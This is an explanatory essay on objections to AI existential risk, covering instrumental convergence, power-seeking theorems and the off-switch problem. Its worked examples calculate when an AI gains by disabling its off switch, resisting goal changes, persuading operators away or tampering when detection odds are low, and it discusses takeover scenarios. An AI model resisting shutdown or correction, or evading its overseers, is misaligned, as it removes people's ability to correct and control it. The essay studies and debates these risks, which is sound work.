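# Three common objections to AI existential risk: AI would not want to harm us, a friendly AI will come first, and governments will regulate

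## What danger do the three objections deny?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse of civilisation without recovery. The idea reached a wide public on 30 May 2023, when the non-profit Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. The signatories called for the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), though leaders of Meta had not signed.

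Many people respond to the warning with one of three objections. The motive objection is that a machine has no wish to harm anyone. The friendly-AI objection is that developers will build a friendly AI first, meaning a highly capable AI whose goals reliably benefit humanity, and that it will protect us from the others. The regulation objection is that governments will step in. The Statement gives no reasons, so the argument these objections answer has to come from other sources, and explaining it requires a few terms.

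### What it means for a model to have a goal

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that it covers planning and persuasion as well as science. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, whereas a plain chatbot only answers questions. Alignment means making an AI pursue what its developers or users intend, and an AI that pursues something else is misaligned. An aligned AI is not necessarily friendly, since an AI that helps its user poison people as intended is aligned with that user.

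Swoboda and colleagues propose using "existential risk" mainly for extinction, because the public debate is mostly about that. The wider sense, for which they cite the philosopher Toby Ord, still matters here because someone who shows that an AI would leave some people alive has answered the fear of extinction but hasn't shown that those people would ever again decide anything important.

Developers train current models rather than programming their behaviour line by line. They set up a neural network, a large web of simple units joined by connections, and a training algorithm adjusts the strength of those connections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages. In pre-training, the network processes an immense amount of data, much of it text that people wrote, and learns to predict how a passage continues. The algorithm shifts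 the connections a little after each error to make the predictions more accurate. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts tasks, a person or an automatic check scores the attempts, and the algorithm strengthens behaviour that scored highly. Developers can then turn the model into an agent by connecting it to a memory, a web browser and other tools.

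In the sense used here, an AI has a goal to the extent that it steers towards some outcome from many starting points and finds another route when the usual one is blocked. A chess program has the goal of checkmate, though nobody thinks it feels a desire to win. Developers of today's models choose which behaviour to reward, but the goal is whatever tendency the training leaves behind. If people score a model's answers, both true answers and false ones that look right earn high scores. A tendency to be truthful and a tendency to be convincing could therefore do equally well throughout training and lead to different behaviour later.

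### The case in three steps

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, sets out the argument for AI existential risk to look for flaws in it. She divides it into three steps: superhuman AI systems will be goal-directed, their goals will be bad for us, and they will be able to prevail.

She gives three reasons to expect AI systems to be goal-directed. Goal-directed systems are commercially valuable because a customer can give them an objective and let them work out the strategy. Training may produce them even when nobody intends it. And a system with conflicting preferences has a reason, by its own standards, to make itself more consistent, so a weakly goal-directed system may gradually become strongly goal-directed.

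Grace questions how far these forces reach. The danger is clearest with a utility maximiser, an agent that assigns a number to every possible outcome and always takes the action with the highest expected number. Such an agent has a use for anything that gives it leverage over outcomes, which in the limit is everything. A thermostat also steers towards an outcome, but it doesn't seek resources or power to keep the room at 68 degrees. Grace suggests that companies may want something between the two, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company by unforeseen means. In 2022 she could imagine demand being mostly for systems such as GPT and DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about. The market has since moved towards agents. The *International AI Safety Report* describes agents for software engineering, research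 and customer service as increasingly common across industries. How closely these agents resemble a utility maximiser remains an open question.

In Grace's outline, such systems aim at outcomes "about as bad as an empty universe by human lights". Goals that are both useful and safe appear hard to find, partly because agents with very different goals have the same reasons to gather resources and keep themselves running (a claim known as instrumental convergence). Many goals appear to be useful for a while and ruinous later. For example, an AI whose only goal is to maximise a company's revenue might serve the company well until it had the means to pursue revenue at everyone else's expense. Even if humanity agreed on acceptable goals, nobody has a procedure for putting a chosen goal into a powerful model.

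Grace replies that this last point is less conclusive than it seems. A model's goals don't have to exactly match the goals its developers train for, since people also differ in their values and mostly manage to live together. Image models learned to draw human faces with few gross errors, and if models learn human values equally well, the difference may be small enough. She concedes that the difference could be very large if a model understood its situation and behaved well in training only to get out of training, because its real goal could then be almost anything.

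The last step, that the systems will prevail, has a fast and a slow version. In the fast one, an AI invents decisive technology or improves itself in a rapid cycle. In the slow one, AI systems earn and win a growing share of power and resources because they are better at it than people. Grace counters both by observing that humans owe their power largely to shared knowledge and cooperation, and only in small part to individual brains. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann among them. This is a good reason to doubt that one system slightly cleverer than a person could take over the world, but a weaker reason to doubt that a large population of such systems could. Grace guesses that AI would be better than humans at both absorbing shared knowledge and coordinating.

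AI Impacts later restated the case under the name "competent non-aligned agents" and added that anyone making it must explain why corporations, which also pursue their own goals more competently than any individual, have not already wiped us out. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California that has argued the case for longer than almost anyone, has far fewer doubts. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) emphasises that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that the program AlphaGo Zero went from no knowledge of the board game Go to superhuman play in three days. MIRI concludes that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI made the same case to general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It,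 Everyone Dies*.

### Where each objection strikes

People who raise the motive objection deny that an AI's goals will be bad. This view is common. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, an online essay that sorts sceptics by the first step of the argument they reject, cites a British poll. Among respondents who put the risk of an AI catastrophe below 1%, 35% said that AI would not want to defeat humanity, and 34% said that it would not be able to.

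People who raise the friendly-AI objection can grant that some systems will have bad goals. They deny that such systems will prevail, because they expect a more powerful friendly AI to be there already to stop them. This requires somebody to succeed, at least once and early enough, in giving a very capable AI good goals. Anything that makes this hard also makes it harder to build the friendly AI they are relying on.

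Grace's steps describe what happens if people build superhuman systems. The regulation objection denies that this condition will be met, because governments will stop anyone from building or releasing the dangerous ones. Swoboda and colleagues examine a similar argument, which they call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. It holds that humanity will have several chances to prevent a catastrophe: it can decline to build the system, keep it away from weapons, keep the economy dependent on human labour, or shut the system down. The psychologist Steven Pinker gave a short version when he wrote that the remedy for a malevolent doomsday computer is "straightforward: don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues see little promise in the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists, because a system with superhuman skill at planning and persuasion could probably obtain resources and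 allies without permission. If they are right, the regulation objection depends almost entirely on what governments do before such a system is built.

The three objections do not cover everything that people mean by AI risk. Swoboda and colleagues separate the danger of AI with bad goals from the danger of accidents and misuse, such as a small group using an obedient model to design a pathogen. In cases of misuse, the motive comes from humans, so the objection that AI would not want to harm us does not apply, though the objection that governments will regulate AI might.

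### Removing the risk and lowering it

People often offer these objections as reasons to stop worrying altogether, and their opponents often reply as if a single gap in an objection made it worthless. Both run together two claims: that an objection removes the risk, and that it lowers it. Writing the case as a product of probabilities keeps them apart:

P(catastrophe) = P(built) × P(goal-directed, if built) × P(bad goals, if built and goal-directed) × P(prevails, if all of these)

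The regulation objection lowers the term for building, the motive objection lowers the term for bad goals, and the friendly-AI objection lowers the term for prevailing. An objection removes the risk only if it brings its term to zero or very near it. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four terms is 0.8, so their product is about 0.41. Halving one term brings the product down to about 0.20, and if each of the three objections halves its own term, the result is about 0.05. Together the objections cut the risk to an eighth, though none comes close to refuting the argument alone. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* also observes, without the numbers, that weaker versions of several sceptical positions can add up to a case against doom, although many sceptics rest their view on a single point.

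Nobody can estimate the formula's terms separately and then multiply them, because each term assumes that the earlier ones have come true. A hard race between companies, for example, could simultaneously weaken regulation, leave less time for alignment and shorten the period in which a friendly AI has no rivals. The formula also treats AI as one system, while there may be thousands. If nine in ten have harmless goals, the motive objection is true of the typical AI, but the outcome depends on whether anything can hold back the rest.

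How much an objection must show also depends on whose claim it answers. MIRI expects extinction by default, which requires every term to be high, so a credible reason to halve even one of them is already a serious reply. The 2023 Statement claims only that the risk deserves priority, which can hold even if several terms are halved.

### Earlier lists and the parties today

All three objections have a shorter history than it might seem. Kaj Sotala's 2007 list, *14 objections against AI/Friendly AI/The Singularity answered*, already includes the complaint that the idea of a hostile AI projects human traits onto a machine. The sides are reversed on friendly AI, though. The objector doubts that anyone can build one, because a superintelligence could rewrite itself and discard what its makers put in, and Sotala answers that an AI that cared about humanity would have no motive to do so. None of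 the fourteen objections mentions governments; the nearest is the hope that progress will be gradual and that methods will turn up along the way.

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) sorted about 35 objections into six groups, with "Superintelligence is Benevolence" among the ethical ones and "AI Regulation Will Prevent Problems" among the miscellaneous. It did not list the objection that a protective AI will arrive first. A 2023 paper with the same title, by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, distinguished deniers, who dismiss the danger, from sceptics, who accept some danger but doubt its extent. It also classified the objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", which assumes that they are wrong. Swoboda and colleagues treat the sceptics more fairly. They note that sceptical arguments appear mostly in interviews and opinion pieces and seldom in scholarly form, and they restate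 three of them with explicit premises and conclusions: the checkpoints argument, the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, and the claim that the real problem is human frailty. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023.

The dispute has intensified in 2026. The *International AI Safety Report*, which covers evidence from before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities to escape human control permanently. In September 2026, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Meta's leaders had not signed the 2023 Statement, but in November its chief AI officer, Alexandr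 Wang, warned that people might lose control of self-improving AI, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

Prominent sceptics do not all rely on the three objections. Forlini (2026) is headlined *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, sees the greater danger in a few companies controlling what everyone reads, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). *Why They Disagree (2025)* reconstructs the investor Marc Andreessen's case as a charge that predictions of extinction are unfalsifiable, and that they contradict themselves by imagining an AI clever enough to destroy the world but dim enough to follow a rule blindly. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip-maker Nvidia, said of Hinton's estimate of a 10% or greater risk that coming from a scientist "doesn't make it scientific". Hinton answered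 that nobody can calculate the risk of a technology that has never existed, and that Nvidia profits from rapid development, according to Geo.tv's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026).

Pinker took up the subject again in the autumn, when he and the blogger Scott Alexander exchanged open letters. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) called Pinker's public writing on the topic "dishonorable". Pinker (2026) returned to the dispute in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*

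## Must an AI be hostile to be dangerous?

### The argument from evolution

LeCun has argued for about a decade that only a deliberately hostile machine could take over the world. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a Facebook post in which he wrote that such a machine would have to be "specifically designed to be malevolent and unstoppable". He added that building it would take a series of stupid engineering mistakes, like building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine and no brakes. He marked the post as not really serious, but he has kept defending the claim.

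LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador make the full argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published on Scientific American's website in September 2019. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal, and they argue that it does not supply the goal itself. Natural selection gave animals instincts to survive and reproduce because those that pursued these aims left more descendants. Our primate ancestors also used intelligence to gain social rank, which is why people find it hard to imagine a highly intelligent being that doesn't want power. An AI has no such ancestry, so in their view it needs no survival instinct and can serve whatever goals people set for it.

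LeCun and Zador infer from other species that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, yet they live largely alone and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. Males of both species do fight, but over mates. In a later post, reported in The Decoder's *'Apex species'*, LeCun granted that AI systems will one day be more intelligent than people in every domain. He still expects humans to remain dominant, because they are the ones with the urge to dominate. He argues that the cleverest person in a company does not automatically become the boss, and that developers will design AI to resemble a brilliant employee with no wish to run the company.

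Pinker came to the same view from psychology. In his answer to the website Edge's annual question, *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he wrote that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Shermer (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, repeats Pinker's suggestion that AI might just as naturally develop "along female lines", good at solving problems and uninterested in dominating anyone. Pinker also makes an argument about engineering. In an essay that the website ArtsJournal reposted as *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he says that a system that made paperclips and ignored every other goal would be "artificially stupid", and that no technologically sophisticated society would build one and put it in charge. In 2015 he wrote that progress is slow enough for people to test and correct each version.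 He also asked why an AI would want to disable its safeguards.

People who fear AI accept much of this. *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes Pinker's remark that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence itself", which is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Both sides agree that a machine does not become power-hungry merely by becoming clever. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on natural selection and advanced AI, suggests calling the mistaken belief that it does "biomorphism", but notes that other writers think the argument from evolution is falsely reassuring.

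LeCun and Zador rule out only one source of a drive for power, which is natural selection among machines. Today's models learn from text written by people, who did evolve, so training could pass on some human dispositions. More importantly, a machine could seek power without any such disposition, because power would help with whatever job it was doing.

### Indifference is enough

Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of MIRI, replied to LeCun's post that he knew of nobody who worried about a malevolent AI. The worry is that an AI will harm people while pursuing some other goal. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that maximises the number of paperclips does not hate people, but it could turn the atoms in their bodies into paperclips. The economist Bryan Caplan, replying to Yudkowsky on the blog EconLog in 2016, accepted this argument but still saw little cause for alarm. He pointed out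 that no creature or group is automatically nice, and he expected dangerous AI chiefly because governments would build it on purpose. He also doubted that AI systems would gain capabilities quickly. One can therefore accept that an AI could kill people without malice and still think the risk is low, but this requires an argument other than the absence of malice.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has described how an indifferent machine can do damage. When a system optimises a function of many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those, the result may be terrible for them. Muehlhauser quotes this passage to argue against LeCun.

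Suppose a chemical plant has 100 units of electricity to divide between production and cleaning its waste water. If the objective counts only tonnes produced, the best plan gives all 100 units to production, even if a single unit for cleaning would have kept the river alive. A manager can add a rule that cleaning must receive at least 20 units. The best plan then gives it exactly 20, and anything else that the objective omits and production can use, such as the workers' rest breaks, is still pushed to an extreme. The plant harms the river because cleaning competes with production for electricity. Things that don't compete with the objective are in much less danger.

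Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that this picture suits systems whose objective someone must write as a formula. A language model has learned from large amounts of text what people usually leave unsaid. Thorstad gave GPT-4o only the aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, as happens in one of Russell's stories. The model refused and gave the right moral reasons. This is a good answer to the claim that a machine will take every instruction literally. It is weaker evidence about what a more capable agent will do when training has rewarded it for results, since a model can correctly describe what an instruction leaves out without its behaviour depending on it.

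The general form of the indifference argument is instrumental convergence, on which Grace's outline of the case relies. The researcher Steve Omohundro set it out in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve a final one. Bostrom claims that some instrumental goals would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists the usual candidates. The most obvious is staying in existence, since a machine that no longer runs cannot fetch coffee or make paperclips. Another is keeping the final goal unchanged, because a paperclip maximiser converted into a paperclip minimiser will leave fewer paperclips behind. The list also includes resources, information,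 better reasoning and open options. Tarsney observes that most of these are forms of power, and Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, formulates instrumental convergence as the hypothesis that, by default, sufficiently strategic and intelligent agents will have instrumental incentives to gain and keep power.

### The off switch

Russell's standard example is a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. He used it in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, a record of a Facebook thread about the 2019 article. There is some chance, however small, that a person will switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing that button. Russell argues that this happens without anyone building in hatred, emotions or a survival instinct.

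Suppose a machine completes its task with probability 0.9 if nobody interferes, and there is a 0.2 chance that an operator will switch it off before it can finish. A completed task scores 1 and anything else scores 0. The machine's expected score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 if the switch works and 0.9 if it is disabled. Disabling the switch therefore raises the expected score by 0.18, and a machine that always takes the action with the higher expected score will do it whenever the penalty for doing so is below 0.18. This is one answer to Pinker's question of why an AI would want to disable its safeguards.

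The gain is the chance of shutdown multiplied by the chance of success, so it shrinks if either does. With a shutdown risk of 0.01, the gain is 0.009, and a small penalty is enough to deter the machine. Russell's robot presses the button at any risk of shutdown because pressing it carries no penalty.

Zador's objection was about this cost. He wrote that attacking people is dangerous for a robot that is not omnipotent, since they may retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. An omnipotent robot would have countless gentler options, such as putting a force field around its switch. That did not reassure Russell, because a machine that nobody can ever switch off is one of the things he wants to prevent. Zador's point about retaliation is stronger. Suppose that operators will permanently shut down the machine if they catch it tampering. If they have a one in four chance of catching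 it, tampering yields 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675, and the machine is better off leaving the switch alone. If they have a one in ten chance, tampering yields 0.81 and the machine goes ahead. In this example, people are safe as long as the chance of detection is above 0.2. A more capable machine would presumably be harder to catch.

LeCun wrote that once the robot has brought the coffee, its self-preservation instinct disappears and you can turn it off. He is right, because a robot with no task left gains nothing by disabling its off switch. An animal, by contrast, goes on trying to stay alive after every meal. But the robot's incentive to disable the switch lasts as long as the task does, and some of the most valuable jobs, such as running an electricity grid, have no natural end.

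He also argued that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired ones, since otherwise solitary animals such as orangutans would try to dominate each other. The switch example supports the claim that instrumental goals are weaker, because the machine can never lose more from a working switch than the task is worth. Yet a weak drive is enough to determine what the machine does if nothing stronger opposes it. An orangutan feeds alone and gains little by dominating others, so a purely instrumental account also predicts that it would not try.

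Some people who warn about AI blur the two accounts. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) questions Hinton's remark about AI agents that "They want to survive like we do." Asked whether Claude had a survival instinct, Hinton answered with the instrumental argument that a sufficiently intelligent agent able to form subgoals will see that it needs to survive. That argument does not show that AI agents want to survive "like we do".

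### Which goals would leave the switch alone?

LeCun's main reply in the 2019 debate was that nobody would build in such a goal, because one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms. Several changes to the goal do remove the incentive in the example.

The simplest fix is a penalty for touching the switch. Any penalty above 0.18 is enough here, but the designers have to set it for the most valuable task the machine will ever take on. If completing a task is worth 100, disabling the switch gains the machine 18, so the penalty must be larger than that. It also has to cover every other way of getting the same result. A machine that loses 0.3 for disabling the switch loses nothing for persuading the operator to go home early, unless the designers penalized that too. Richard Mallah, another participant in the debate,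 argued more generally that there are too many such caveats to write each one into an objective.

Designers could instead give the machine a credit of 0.9 whenever the operator switches it off. Its expected score with a working switch would then be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.9, the same as it would get by disabling the switch. But the credit has to be right. A credit of 0.8 leaves a small incentive to disable the switch, while a credit of 1 raises the expected score with a working switch to 0.92, so the machine can gain by provoking the operator into switching it off.

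LeCun put more weight on people's ability to correct objectives. He noted that Facebook stopped maximising clicks when the side effects became clear, and that engineers can alter a machine's objective directly, which nobody can do with a human being. Russell replied that Facebook had proved his point by giving an immensely powerful system the wrong objective to begin with. Correction is also easy only if the machine does not already have a reason to prevent it. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that the operator will replace the machine's goal with another, so that the original task never gets done. By the standard of its present goal, the machine loses 0.18, just as it would from the same risk of shutdown. This is why Omohundro and Bostrom put goal preservation on their lists.

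In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) thinks the answer lies in how a machine responds to a request. His dog would rather eat the disgusting thing it has found than leave it, but once told to drop it, the dog would rather drop it. A machine could likewise prefer to keep working until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. In the example, it is enough that honouring an explicit request matters more than finishing the task.

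Russell favours another route to the same behaviour, in which the machine is unsure what people want. Such a machine can treat the operator's attempt to switch it off as evidence that carrying on would do harm. Suppose carrying on is worth 0.9 if the operator is wrong and −1 if the operator is right, while stopping is worth 0. If the machine thinks each is equally likely, defying the operator has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.05, so it stops. If it gives the operator only a 0.1 chance of being right, defiance is worth 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.71, and it resists. This route therefore works only if the machine does not become too sure of itself and continues to care about the harm.

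A more radical proposal is to train agents that have no preference about how long they run. Elliott Thornley developed the idea, and Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested it in 2026 on small grid worlds, where an agent moves from square to square collecting coins. These agents compare only outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. In the example, this removes any incentive to disable the switch. Whatever the machine does, it scores 0 if the operator is going to switch it off and 0.9 if not.

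Thorstad compares this to a man who decides not to pay his taxes because, whether or not he goes to jail, he would rather have kept his money. The man ignores the effect of his choice on whether he goes to jail, just as the agents ignore the effect of their choices on how long they will run. As a result, the agents can miss rewards. In one grid, an agent can press a button that extends its run from two steps to five, long enough to collect both coins. An ordinary agent presses it, but an agent with no preference between short and long runs chooses between them at random, and would do so even if the longer run offered a thousand coins. Thorstad calls such losses a safety tax, and doubts that developers should accept them before anyone has shown that resistance to shutdown is a serious problem.

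LeCun is therefore right that the incentive to resist is not inevitable. But each of these remedies requires developers to give a model's goals a specific property and to know that they have succeeded. Bengio, who moderated much of the exchange, suspected that the two sides really differed in how much risk they would tolerate. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of fixing the problem, while Russell was not willing to take that risk with everyone's lives.

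### Do most goals favour power?

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Alexander Turner and colleagues set out to prove that most goals give a machine reason to seek power. If only a few unusual goals did, developers could hope to avoid them by luck. The paper has become the main formal support for instrumental convergence.

A toy case illustrates the central idea. An agent has two possible actions. One leads only to outcome A, and the other leads to a junction from which the agent can go on to B, C or D. Because we know nothing about the agent's goal, we treat the value of each outcome as a random draw from the same distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, so the best one lies beyond the junction three times in four. An observer who didn't know the agent's goal would therefore bet that it will go to the junction.

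The result is the same for any four different numbers. They can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and the highest number falls on A in 6 of them and on B, C or D in the other 18. Turner and colleagues use the same kind of count to define what is true for "most" goals. They shuffle a goal's rewards among the possible states and count how many of the shuffled versions favour each action.

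Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure a position's power by taking the value of the best future an agent can reach from it and averaging that value over the goals the agent might have. The measure leaves out the reward for the position itself and adjusts for how heavily the agent discounts the future. In the toy case, if values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the junction has a power of 0.75 and outcome A has a power of 0.5. One position offers more options than another if its possible futures include a relabelled copy of all those available from the other. Turner and colleagues prove that a position offering more options has at least as much power for most goals and that, under certain conditions, moving towards more options is the best action for most goals.

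Shutdown matters here because the usual model treats it as a state that leads only to itself, like outcome A in the diagram. Thorstad explains the theorem with an example from the original paper, in which an agent can shut itself down, enter a room on the left, or enter a room on the right that allows slightly more movement. For most goals, the right-hand room is at least as good as the left, and the left-hand room is at least as good as shutdown. Only a rather special set of rewards makes shutdown the best choice.

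Turner and colleagues' theorems describe optimal policies, meaning perfect plans for a given reward. They left extending the theory to the policies that real systems learn for future work. The more alarming claim, that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at everyone else's expense, is a conjecture about agents that hardly discount the future.

### Do trained goals resemble random draws?

Developers do not train a model by choosing its goals at random. Turner thought the earlier debate among LeCun, Russell and others was weak because it overlooked this. In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, written under his online name, TurnTrout, he complained that they had never realised what they should be debating, which was how probable it is, given what we believe about the objectives an agent might have, that seeking power is the best policy for it, or that training produces power-seeking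 behaviour.

Thorstad's criticism starts from the fact that an agent acts on the goal it has. In the toy case, an agent whose goal is to reach A goes to A, even though 18 of the 24 shuffled versions of its goal would have sent it somewhere else. Those other versions would matter if a slightly different training run could easily have produced one of them, but the theorem contains no information about training.

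He adds an objection that he calls Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent can move around for ever. The theorem then implies that most goals favour going to Dreamland and staying there. Similarly, if A in the toy case is split into ten slightly different versions, the first action is best 10 times in 13. If we accept this result, we have an easy way to make AI safe. One could reply that a sensible agent would value all ten versions much alike, but that gives up the assumption that made shutdown look unattractive, namely that values are spread over outcomes at random. The objection is strong because it means that the figure of three in four depends on how somebody chose to divide up the world.

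A later theorem, published by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár in 2023, does take training into account. They assume that a trained agent behaves well in every situation it met in training, and that all goals consistent with this behavior are equally likely. Under these assumptions, training does not constrain the agent's goal in situations it has never met. They then construct a new situation in which most of the remaining goals would lead the agent to avoid shutdown. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad disputes the assumption that these goals are equally likely. Someone who has never seen an unattended albino snake still knows not to steal it, because they have learned about theft in general. Models also learn general features of situations, and one that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

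Thorstad is surely right that equal probability is a poor description of how models generalise. But the snake example differs from the situation of interest, because no developer can give a model a real opportunity to take control of the world and then correct it if it does so. Thorstad accepts that training may include too few examples of shutdown requests and catastrophic risks, and that adding more would be sensible, but he regards this as a separate worry for which the theorem provides no evidence.

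Thorstad's other criticism is that an agent won't necessarily pursue power just because power would help with a goal, let alone pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. He has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Agents have many goals, and one can restrain another. An argument from instrumental convergence to catastrophe therefore has to show that an AI would give human welfare so little weight that almost any gain in power outweighs it. This is the most useful point in either of his papers because it shows what evidence is missing. The machine in the off-switch example had only one goal. If it also had the goal of avoiding harm to people, that harm would count against the action, and the machine's choice would depend on whether the harm counted for more or less than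 0.18.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whose work Thorstad and Tarsney both discuss, agrees that an agent with unknown goals may tend to keep its options open. But he doubts that this leads to a takeover, because disempowering humanity could also close off options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Gallow also warns against settling the argument by definition. If power means the ability to pursue your ends without giving anything up, then it is useful to everyone by definition, and we learn little about the world from that.

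Tarsney tries to preserve what is right in the idea. He considers agents that maximise the expected value of outcomes, with values drawn at random, and measures power by the range of different sets of odds over outcomes that an agent can produce. If one position lets an agent produce every set of odds that another does, and some more, an agent with random values is more likely than not to choose the stronger position. If the stronger position extends the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and will accept at least a small risk to get there. Survival usually fits this description. An agent that has stopped running can produce only one set of odds, and it could normally have produced the same odds by staying on and doing nothing.

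In most real choices, each option opens some possibilities and closes others. Tarsney first tries a looser measure of power, which ignores which particular outcomes an agent can influence, and finds that it predicts less. In his example, one path gives outcomes A, B and C chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other path lets the agent choose between chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 for the same outcomes. The second path counts as more powerful because it offers the first path's chances with A and B swapped, plus another set. But an agent that prefers A to B will always take the first path, and an agent that prefers B to A will always take the second. A random agent is equally likely to have either preference, so the second path's additional power doesn't make the agent more likely to choose it.

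Tarsney concludes that no measure of power that qualifies as a convergent goal can rank every pair of options, so observers who know nothing about an agent's final goals will often be unable to predict what it does. He makes an exception for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. A position from which an agent could bring about any outcome includes everything that other positions offer, so ranking it first involves no trade-off. This exception should worry sceptics somewhat, because it is the case that matters for existential risk. However, Tarsney does not endorse the whole argument, because he is unsure how hard it will be to train undesirable tendencies out of an AI.

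LeCun's claim that a machine would need an evolved urge to dominate is wrong, because the off-switch example involves no urge of any kind. But the theorems do not give a probability that a real AI would seek power, because nobody has shown that training picks goals even roughly at random. The sceptic's better argument is that training on human language and human feedback gives models several goals at once, including some concern for people, and that these goals restrain each other. The evidence for this has to come from observing how models behave.

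### Weakly goal-directed systems

Both Turner and Tarsney assume an agent that consistently picks the best action by its own standards. Grace doubts that useful systems will be like this. She uses the term "pseudo-agent" for a machine that pushes towards a goal without being a true maximiser, and notes that every physical system is one, because full maximisation would take an impossible amount of computation. The danger depends on where a system lies on the scale between an ordinary thermostat and one that would build a mining empire to keep the room warm.

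Grace's example near the safe end is a household robot made of an enormous number of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It could tidy a house reliably, but it would never look for a new way to do so, and it would not tend to become more consistent unless one of its reflexes happened to alter the others. Even a system that did try to become more consistent might make little progress. Grace describes one that ranks apples above bananas, bananas level with oranges, oranges above pears, and pears above apples. It detects that it is inconsistent about oranges and pears and starts treating them as equal, but its preferences are still circular because it still ranks pears above apples and apples above bananas.

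Grace expects companies to want something short of a maximiser, because if systems close to maximisers tend to do serious damage, they will do minor damage long before that, and customers will dislike it. She admits that the market will probably still settle on more goal-directedness than would be best for society, because some of the harm falls on people who are not customers.

The off-switch example shows how much this objection can establish. The reflex robot never compares 0.72 with 0.9. It leaves the switch alone because it does not look for ways round obstacles, which also means it cannot cope if somebody moves the furniture. Customers pay for agents that can handle such changes. An agent that searches for a way round a locked door or a failed program may, in the same search, find that the off switch could also stop it from finishing.

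Useful agents are not necessarily dangerous. A good employee works around a broken printer but does not forge the manager's signature, so an agent can be resourceful within limits. Grace's picture of a safe future includes many such systems, such as an AI that plans for Walmart's profits as a businessman would, without building technology to manipulate everybody's brains. The objection succeeds if training reliably produces such limits along with the resourcefulness. Customers' wishes alone do not guarantee this, because customers can reject only the failures they notice.

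### Short-term goals

Grace's other objection is that taking over the world is worthwhile only for an agent that cares about the distant future. Someone who only wants to win their current timed chess game should not spend the time earning money to invest in better chess-playing. If most AI systems have goals like this, they have no reason to begin long and dangerous schemes.

A short time horizon limits how much power is worth pursuing. Suppose an AI produces one unit a day, but could double its rate by first spending 30 days acquiring resources and producing nothing. If it cares only about the next 50 days, working steadily yields 50 units, while the second plan yields 40. The second plan yields more only if the AI cares about more than 60 days, so an agent set to finish a job by the end of the week would have no reason to choose it.

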